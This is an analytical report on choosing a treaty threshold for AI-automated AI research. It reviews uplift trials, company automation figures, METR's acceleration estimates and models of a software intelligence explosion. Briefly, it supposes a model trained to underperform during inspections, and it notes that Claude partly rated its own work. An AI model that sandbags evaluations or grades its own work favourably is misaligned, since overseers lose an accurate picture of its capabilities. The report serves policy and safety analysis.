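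"Recursive self-improvement" is a poor term for a treaty. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (tecunningham, 2026) includes a 2007 definition by MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who meant an AI designed to understand and modify itself. AI companies now usually mean an AI that designs and develops its successor without human help. Neither definition covers an AI that writes most of the code for the next model while people direct it.

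The task-based scale defines its levels precisely, but someone still has to assign them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes that companies have no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. These ratings may still show a trend within one company, but a rival government would hardly accept ratings from the company's own model.

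### A laboratory where AI writes 90% of the code

AI could write 90% of a laboratory's code while people still chose every experiment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic described itself in mid-2026 as being on a similar path, with AI making research more efficient while people keep control of its direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code.

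The imagined laboratory has clearly automated most of its coding. On Epoch AI's scale, many of its coding tasks would be at level 3 or 4, while choosing experiments would be at level 2 or below, so the laboratory has no single level. It probably meets OpenAI's High level, since its researchers have something like a capable engineer helping them. It hasn't shown that it has an automated coder, because people still write a tenth of the code, and that may be the hardest part.

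Whether it has automated the work of an entry-level researcher is harder to say. Junior researchers often work on experiments that someone else chose, so humans could still be choosing the experiments after junior work had been automated. But junior researchers also have to notice when a result looks wrong and find out why, and the share of code AI writes is weak evidence of whether it can do that.

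Applying the layoff test that Clymer and colleagues propose requires calculating how much output a laboratory would lose by giving up AI and how much it would lose by laying off half its staff. Suppose coding used to take half the staff's time and AI has cut that part by 90%. The same work now takes 55% as long, so the laboratory gets about 1.8 times as much done, and giving up AI would reduce its output by 45%. If everyone contributes equally, laying off half the staff would reduce output by 50%, and the laboratory falls just short of the threshold. If the half laid off did only 40% of the work, the laboratory would already have crossed the threshold.

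It would be much further from doubling the speed of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that this would take about as much help from AI as making every researcher work five times faster, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which would mean about 40. Under the assumptions above, even instant coding would only double the staff's output, because the other half of their work would take as long as before. On any of these estimates, the laboratory would have to automate much more than coding to double the speed of progress.

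The share of code written by AI can also be misleading because AI changes what people choose to do. A reader commenting on a Redwood Research post called the fraction of work done by AI "relatively useless" for this reason. If AI writes thousands of small analysis programs that nobody would have written by hand, its share rises a lot even if research speeds up only a little.

"People choose every experiment" is just as ambiguous. A researcher at one laboratory might think for a week before choosing, while a researcher at another might accept the first item on a list that AI produced. The second laboratory could be close to automating the whole cycle, but both would look the same in a report that recorded only who made the final choice. Inspectors would learn more from how often people rejected or changed the AI's proposals.

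### Comparing four possible lines

A good treaty line would let inspectors measure automation before a developer could exploit it. It would also be hard to cross in secret, give governments time to act, and keep ordinary software tools legal. None of the four obvious candidates meets all these tests.

A threshold set at AI doing most of the coding would be the easiest to measure, since companies can record which code AI wrote, and it would give governments the most warning. A developer could still lower the figure by counting any code that a person had edited as human work. The greater problem is that a ceiling at this level would also block models meant for ordinary software work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points out that much of AI research is essentially software engineering, such as making complex programs run more efficiently. A model that can write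 the code for a training run can usually write a bank's payment system too. Several leading companies have already crossed this threshold, so the ceiling would block new coding tools without removing the models that crossed it.

The other extreme is to set the line at AI that carries out the whole research cycle without people. That ceiling would spare nearly every tool people now use, but it would probably come too late. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it. MIRI's worries about enforcement also apply well before that point, since an AI that needs occasional advice from one expert would still be extremely useful to a secret project. A company could also stay below the line indefinitely by keeping one person to approve each step.

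A threshold set as a multiple of past progress, such as Anthropic's doubling, is closest to what people fear about automated research, and it would exempt any tool that doesn't speed up AI development. But it measures a company's progress, while a ceiling applies to single models. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a report saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true. Progress depends on a company's chips, staff and other models, so nobody could say what size of training run would double it.

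Speed is also hard to measure, even with exceptional access. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the company's private data, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimated a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 by October, a range that could put Anthropic well below its threshold or well above it. METR also had to estimate how much of the change was due to AI, and put the share at about 80%.

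A developer could hide a speed-up fairly easily by keeping its best models private. Anthropic's benchmark data show a clear acceleration only when they include unreleased models, as Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking still showed no recent acceleration, according to the Institute for Progress. Letting evaluators in helps only partly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing this evidence could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That is a reasonable concern, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust conclusions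 it couldn't check.

Measuring speed also takes time that governments may not have. OpenAI's Critical level includes progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Three months at that speed would bring fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone could confirm that the company had crossed the line. Anthropic's use of forecasts in November avoids some of this delay, but a treaty that used forecasts would depend on whose forecast governments believed.

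The ability to do an entry-level researcher's work is a better basis for a ceiling, mainly because inspectors can test a single model for it. They could give the model unpublished research projects of the kind a company assigns to new staff and see whether it finishes them without help and at a reasonable cost. Governments would then use results from smaller models to set the ceiling some distance below the size at which they expected a model to pass.

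The tests would not give clear-cut results. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Benchmarks for parts of the work also go out of date quickly. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published research, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could answer research questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

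A model may also be more useful after staff have learned to work with it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore measures a model's effect on research only after an adjustment period, for example six months. An inspector who tests a new model for a week could underestimate it, especially if the developer supplied poor tools or had trained the model to underperform. Inspectors could reduce this risk by bringing their own tools and testing the model again later.

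This line would still allow coding assistants that need frequent direction. It would probably rule out new versions of the most capable software agents, because long research projects and long commercial software projects require many of the same skills. It would leave some time to act, since junior researchers need supervision. But a company can run thousands of copies of an AI junior researcher, and nobody knows how much a few good supervisors could achieve with them.

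AI might also improve without doing anything that resembles a junior researcher's job. Clymer and colleagues describe a model that generates training data, learns from it, and then generates better data. Epoch AI accepts that its task list could miss this kind of progress. A treaty based on the entry-level line would therefore need to allow a response to unexpectedly fast improvement, however a developer achieved it. The speed of improvement would be a useful extra warning, even though it is a poor way to choose the ceiling.

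### What evidence could move the line

The case for an early line depends partly on how much faster research staff make AI progress when AI helps them. If Redwood Research's figure of five is about right, AI that does most of a junior researcher's work might come shortly before a large acceleration, and governments would need a wide margin below that line. If the figure is closer to 40, they could allow much more automation. Companies could narrow the range by having some teams work without the newest models for a few months and comparing results, though few would want to lose the output.

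Another uncertainty is whether AI becomes good at choosing experiments soon after it becomes good at running them. The Institute for Progress calls skill at choosing experiments "research taste" and says the evidence that AI is improving at it is less clear than for software engineering. If taste lags by many years, governments that set the ceiling below the abilities of an entry-level researcher would give up useful tools long before they had to. If the two skills improve together, governments would have little time between AI reaching that level and automating the whole research cycle.

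The choice of line also depends on whether better algorithms come mainly from small experiments or from very large ones. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists this among its open questions, and estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an intelligence explosion by a factor of about six. If large experiments are essential, automated researchers with few chips are less dangerous, and a later line might be safe. If small ones are enough, a hidden group could make progress with a modest model and a modest number of chips, which favours stopping earlier.

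A speed-based line would become more practical if outsiders could measure progress reliably. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If evaluators at several companies used the same method and usually agreed, governments could rely more on speed to decide when to tighten a limit. They would still need evidence about individual models to decide how large a training run to allow.

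## How near current systems are to automating AI research

By late 2026, AI systems could do most of the engineering in AI research, and they were probably speeding up progress at Anthropic. They still did badly when researchers asked them to take a whole project from an open question to a publishable answer. The ability to do an entry-level researcher's work is probably the most testable threshold for a treaty. Whether AI systems already meet it depends partly on how much help one expects a junior researcher to need.

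### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure uplift is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

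The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. But the developers also misjudged their own speed, which is still relevant because AI companies continue to cite their employees' estimates as evidence of uplift.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers and by 4% for the others. Both estimates are very uncertain. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI might have made no difference to either group.

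METR thinks the true gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore tended to miss the work where AI helped most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

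*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. The author chose some assumptions that favour high speed-ups to see how much the missing work might matter. This can show how far off METR's result might be, but it can't replace the missing data.

METR decided the trial was too unreliable to continue in the same form. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to work without AI for a while. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might sign up. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would be simpler, but less like their normal work.

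Neither trial says much about AI research directly. Maintaining open-source software involves fewer slow experiments and fewer ideas that turn out to be wrong.

### More code, and what it is worth

Researchers can study workplace records without having to persuade anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured in merged pull requests. These are batches of changes to a program that other developers have accepted.

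The company roughly met its goal in the tenth month. Developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. But other things at the company also changed during that time. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with other developers' output in the same months, and attributed a 46% increase to AI. Two other statistical methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, and the larger of these was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more.

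The gain seemed to grow with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by one estimate it had doubled after nine months. AI helped much more in newer parts of the company's software than in older ones. The company also did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools, so most companies would probably see smaller gains.

After the change, reviewers struggled to keep up because each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to 21%. AI systems took over much of the checking. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of code changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure misses code that works badly or is hard to maintain. He and colleagues add that their study doesn't show how valuable the extra code was.

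People can produce far more code without producing much more value. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These are self-reports, but they suggest that even enthusiastic users see a difference between speed and value. In a comment on a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one reader wrote that easier coding let a team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before. This fits Narayanan's observation that software teams release products only moderately faster even though AI now writes nearly all their code.

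Public AI research shows less automation than these figures might suggest, though the measure is crude. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations and found traces of AI writing in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. The true share must be higher, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace. The leading companies also keep most of their research code private.

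### Why faster coding does not speed up research equally

According to The Next Web, Anthropic calls its own shortage of human code reviewers a textbook example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering. Under this law, when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that don't get faster limit the overall gain.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding and the rest on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 4 hours and the whole project takes 64, so research is about 1.6 times as fast (100/64). In general, if coding takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

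Better coding tools can add very little after that. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 hours, and research would be only 1.67 times as fast as before. To double its speed, the team would have to finish in 50 hours. With coding at 4 hours, the team would have to cut the remaining work from 60 hours to 46 by doing it 1.3 times as fast. A modest improvement in monitoring and analysing experiments could therefore help more than any further improvement in coding.

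The calculation assumes that the team does the same project in the same way. Faster coding might let researchers test ideas they would otherwise not have time for, in which case 1.6 is too low. But someone has to check the AI's code, and if that added 10 hours to the project above, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

The same reasoning limits what a company can claim about its research speed from its code output. If each result needs fixed amounts of code and other work, and the other work gets no faster, a company in this example can't increase its code output by more than two thirds. A company whose output rises tenfold must be writing more code for each result or doing the other work faster too. Only the second would mean that research had become much faster, and code output alone doesn't show which has happened.

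### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Anthropic's index of research tasks is more informative because it also covers work besides coding. On that index, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude still works under supervision when it leads a task. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

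The index weights tasks by the time people spend on them, so it can be put into the same formula. If the 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with anything else, staff would get about 1.35 times as much done. AI does help with other tasks, so the real gain is probably larger. But the rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean research became 26 times faster. Claude also made many of the ratings, so some of the rise may come from how it judged its own work.

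OpenAI claimed in September that it had met its goal of an automated research intern. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was unclear.

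These interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition includes human direction. A human intern also asks for help several times a day. But the definition sets no limit on help, so OpenAI could meet it with a system that saved its researchers very little time.

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) described how often agents finished tasks without help. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models. Researchers were also learning which tasks to hand over, which may explain some of the improvement.

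In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents' time a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000. The Rundown AI points out that such figures measure activity and are weak evidence of the quality of the results. As of August, almost none of the agents' output went toward high-level planning.

In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. By this rough measure, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, assuming 60% of a team with the agents can do as much as the whole team without them. The 40% figure is close to the threshold in Clymer and colleagues' layoff test, which is half the staff.

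The answer is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Anthropic staff that the company's best internal model makes them 12 times as productive. Someone who believed that should be willing to give up more than 90% of their colleagues to keep the model. It seems most likely that people give a lower and more careful answer when they have to imagine what they would lose. But Anthropic's model may also be much better than the agents OpenAI's staff had in mind, and some of OpenAI's staff may have assumed they could fall back on older tools. According to The Indian Express, the estimate of 12 was double what Anthropic staff had reported a few months earlier, and it would be surprising if their real output had doubled in that time.

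OpenAI also interviewed researchers about where the ideas in its recent models had come from. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights about pre-training. They still complained about the agents' research judgement, but one had "no confidence" that people would stay better at choosing ideas. This evidence is anecdotal, but measuring where useful ideas come from would be more informative than another count of code.

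### Whole projects as a test

Most tests of AI research have a model improve a score that a computer can calculate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work closer to a researcher's job, using the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differs from what a model was built to handle.

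Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on AI use, chips for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing folder and fixed it. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The human authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own.

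The agents then gave up on these hypotheses too soon. They ran tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, although they had been encouraged to use it all. AI reviewers rejected most drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

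Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the failures came from one company's model or from how the researchers had set it up.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are known for expecting AI's effects to come slowly. However, their co-authors come from a range of institutions, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the team published one project's logs in full so that others could check its judgement.

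The test was also much harder than entry-level work. Companies don't expect a new researcher to produce a conference paper alone in six days, so an AI system could fail this test and still do most of a junior researcher's job. AI companies may also depend less on open-ended research than academics do. Much of their work is raising a known score, and Kirgis and colleagues list studies in which agents have beaten human experts at that, for example in training small language models efficiently. They say nobody knows how much each kind of work contributes to progress at leading companies. If most of that progress comes from raising known scores, the agents' poor judgement is less of an obstacle than the two rejections suggest.

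### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how AI systems handle longer tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR calculates it. Researchers collect tasks that take from a few seconds to about eight hours, and record how long a human expert needs for each. They then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work for four hours or do everything an expert does in that time.

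The measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This difference matters in research because errors build up. An agent that gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time will get all ten right only about 11% of the time, unless someone catches the mistakes along the way.

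METR's existing tasks are too short to measure the newest models well. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which Anthropic reports was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to create because METR has to find experts who will spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. Until METR has enough of them, time horizons can show that models handle tasks longer than a long working day, but not how far they are from handling a month-long project.

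The tasks are also neater than most research because they have clear goals and a computer can score many of them. Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.5, still did poorly on projects where it had to decide what would count as an answer.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress

In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the technical report it published that month with Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. Six weeks later, METR estimated a factor of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

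These findings differ less than they appear to. METR's figure includes acceleration from all causes. METR attributed 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, and counting only that share gives a speed-up of about 1.7, short of a doubling. However, METR thought that AI's contribution had grown during the year. If so, an average since October 2025 would understate the speed-up reached by October 2026, which may already have exceeded two. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

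METR's estimate is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at a leading company. Its researchers had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to KSL, they also concluded that Anthropic's August public risk report had understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating.

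METR had to judge how much AI had contributed without an experiment showing how Anthropic would have done without it. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores, so it mostly reflects well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest for AI systems to practise on. Progress on vaguer work might be slower. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

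OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of a similar index, while Epoch AI estimates that the industry has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so even this small gap may not be real. Either Anthropic is benefiting much more from AI than OpenAI is, or at least one of the comparisons is misleading.

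METR found a larger speed-up than several close observers had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated research less than a year away. Whether it is that close depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier, which a single year's average can't show.

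### What would show that the line is close

None of these measurements directly tests whether AI can do an entry-level researcher's job. OpenAI counts tasks that its staff chose to hand over, and Kirgis and colleagues set a much harder problem. Testing AI on unpublished entry-level projects would be more direct, especially if junior researchers did some of the projects and the graders didn't know which ones.

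The test should also record how many hours experienced researchers spend helping each side. Junior researchers need supervision too, so it would be unfair to fail an AI system just for needing help. The threshold would be close if AI systems produced work of similar quality with no more supervision and at a similar cost. OpenAI's September figures show only whether anyone intervened, so a two-minute correction counts the same as one that takes an afternoon.

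Companies such as OpenAI could learn more from their existing data by rerunning the same few hundred tasks with each new model. A higher success rate then couldn't come from staff choosing easier work to delegate. It would be particularly worrying if the weakest categories caught up, because agents that monitor training runs perfectly will not speed up research much while people still have to write the difficult code and choose the experiments.

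A company could measure uplift by drawing lots to decide which teams get a new internal model first, then comparing their progress with that of the teams still waiting. Staff may object less to waiting a month for a new model than to giving up one they already use. The lottery would also remove a weakness in a study by He and colleagues, which had to rely on developers who chose for themselves when to start using AI. A month is short for judging research, so the company would need to repeat the comparison with several models.

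Any such test would have to be quick. By the time Kirgis and colleagues published their results, Anthropic had already released Opus 5 and Fable 5, which the team hopes to test next. The rate of success without help on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. A government that relied on a yearly study could easily find that the models it had tested were no longer the ones doing the research.

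## Whether automated research would accelerate itself

AI had probably sped up progress at Anthropic by late 2026, but a speed-up can happen once and then level off. Research would accelerate itself only if each improvement in AI brought the next one sooner. Better AI systems can do more research, which helps bring the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Part of the case for a ceiling below automated research depends on which of these effects is stronger.

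### How the loop works

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) study a hypothetical case in which AI systems do all AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed. They study this case because it leaves out the slow process of making more hardware. Only software could improve, and they define software as everything apart from the chips, such as training methods, data and the tools a model uses.

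In one thought experiment, an AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time, because the number of papers needed triples.

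But if the second doubling needs only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together then take less than eight months, however many there are. Real software would eventually reach physical limits, but it might improve enormously first.

Eth and Davidson express this balance as *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research to date doubles. They count an improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI would.

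One doubling of software therefore takes 1/*r* doublings of total research, so the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of software also needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one.

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the larger workforce finishes it in 0.89 times as long. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. While people do the research, a value above 1 doesn't cause runaway progress, because better software doesn't produce more people.

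Eth and Davidson use a first doubling time of one month as an illustration. At *r* = 0.7, the next four doublings would then take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. At *r* = 1.2, the second would take 27 days, and all later doublings together would fit into about eight more months if *r* did not fall. The two cases look fairly similar for the first few doublings, so a government watching from outside might not be able to tell which was happening.

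### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* in advance by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has grown. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring research by the number of people who had published in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson collected this and several other estimates, all for software that improved while computers were also getting faster.

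| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 0.61 times |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 times |

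Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are weak evidence about AI research. Linear programming and satisfiability solvers don't usually use the neural networks behind modern AI. The last estimate only compares improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Even the image recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. According to Eth and Davidson, OpenAI found that both requirements had fallen at similar rates.

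They then adjust the estimates by judgement. Post-training might double *r*, and so might new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. Fixed hardware would make progress harder, so they reduce the guess to between 0.5 and 2. At the lower end, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at the upper end about 0.71 times as long. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30–60%. This conclusion depends less on the historical data than on the reduction for fixed hardware, which nobody has measured.

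Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall as software approaches the best that fixed hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to lie just above the first fully automated researchers. By their rough estimate, a person uses about a hundredth as much computation growing up as the largest training runs of early 2025 did. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

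Large numbers of AI researchers might also duplicate or hinder each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second factory can double the output of cars, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. The formula above assumes that twice the workforce does twice the useful research. If it does less, any acceleration in progress is more gradual. If only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once, copies beyond that number don't help.

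### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that better software supplies more automated researchers but no more chips for their experiments. Past estimates of *r* may also credit researchers with progress that depended on ever more computing power.

Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a formula. Let *L* be research labour and *K* the compute available for research, each measured relative to today's level. If the two have equal weight, effective research is

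(½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *ρ* is negative, extra labour eventually stops helping unless compute grows too. With compute fixed at today's level and *ρ* = −0.2, unlimited labour can raise effective research by a factor of at most 2^5, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a maximum of about 30 for this value, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. At *ρ* = −1, the maximum would be 2.

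The objection could be correct without being very reassuring, because a thirtyfold speed-up would still compress a year of software progress into about 12 days. Compute has to be a much tighter constraint than *ρ* = −0.2 implies to remove most of the danger.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They used changes in the relative prices of the two, since a company that can easily substitute one for the other should shift towards whichever becomes cheaper. According to a later paper they both co-wrote, the results were inconclusive. The data were poor, and it is unclear whether researchers need more compute for experiments as frontier models get bigger. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest model, a company with the same chips can run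 fewer useful experiments each year as models grow.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run more experiments. Automated researchers could also find bugs before an experiment started, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and choose experiments more carefully. They might also work on tools and prompts, which need little compute to test, and rely more on small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

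These replies are strongest where small experiments are informative. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected automation to help small experiments most, because most of the effort in them goes into writing the code. They were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one, since some new algorithms work only at large scale.

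In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms raised the efficiency of pre-training 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If an automated researcher discovered an algorithm that helped only in models ten times larger than its chips could train, the discovery would be useless until the researcher had more chips. A limit on training compute would then also limit the gains from better algorithms.

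But researchers may have found large-scale methods because their companies kept buying more chips, which gave them little reason to look for anything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the later paper that Whitfill and Wu co-authored, suggests that AI systems confined to fixed compute might look for methods that improve small models. A long-lasting ceiling would give developers who comply with it the same incentive. The history of algorithms under growing compute may therefore be a poor guide to what people or AI systems would find under a ceiling.

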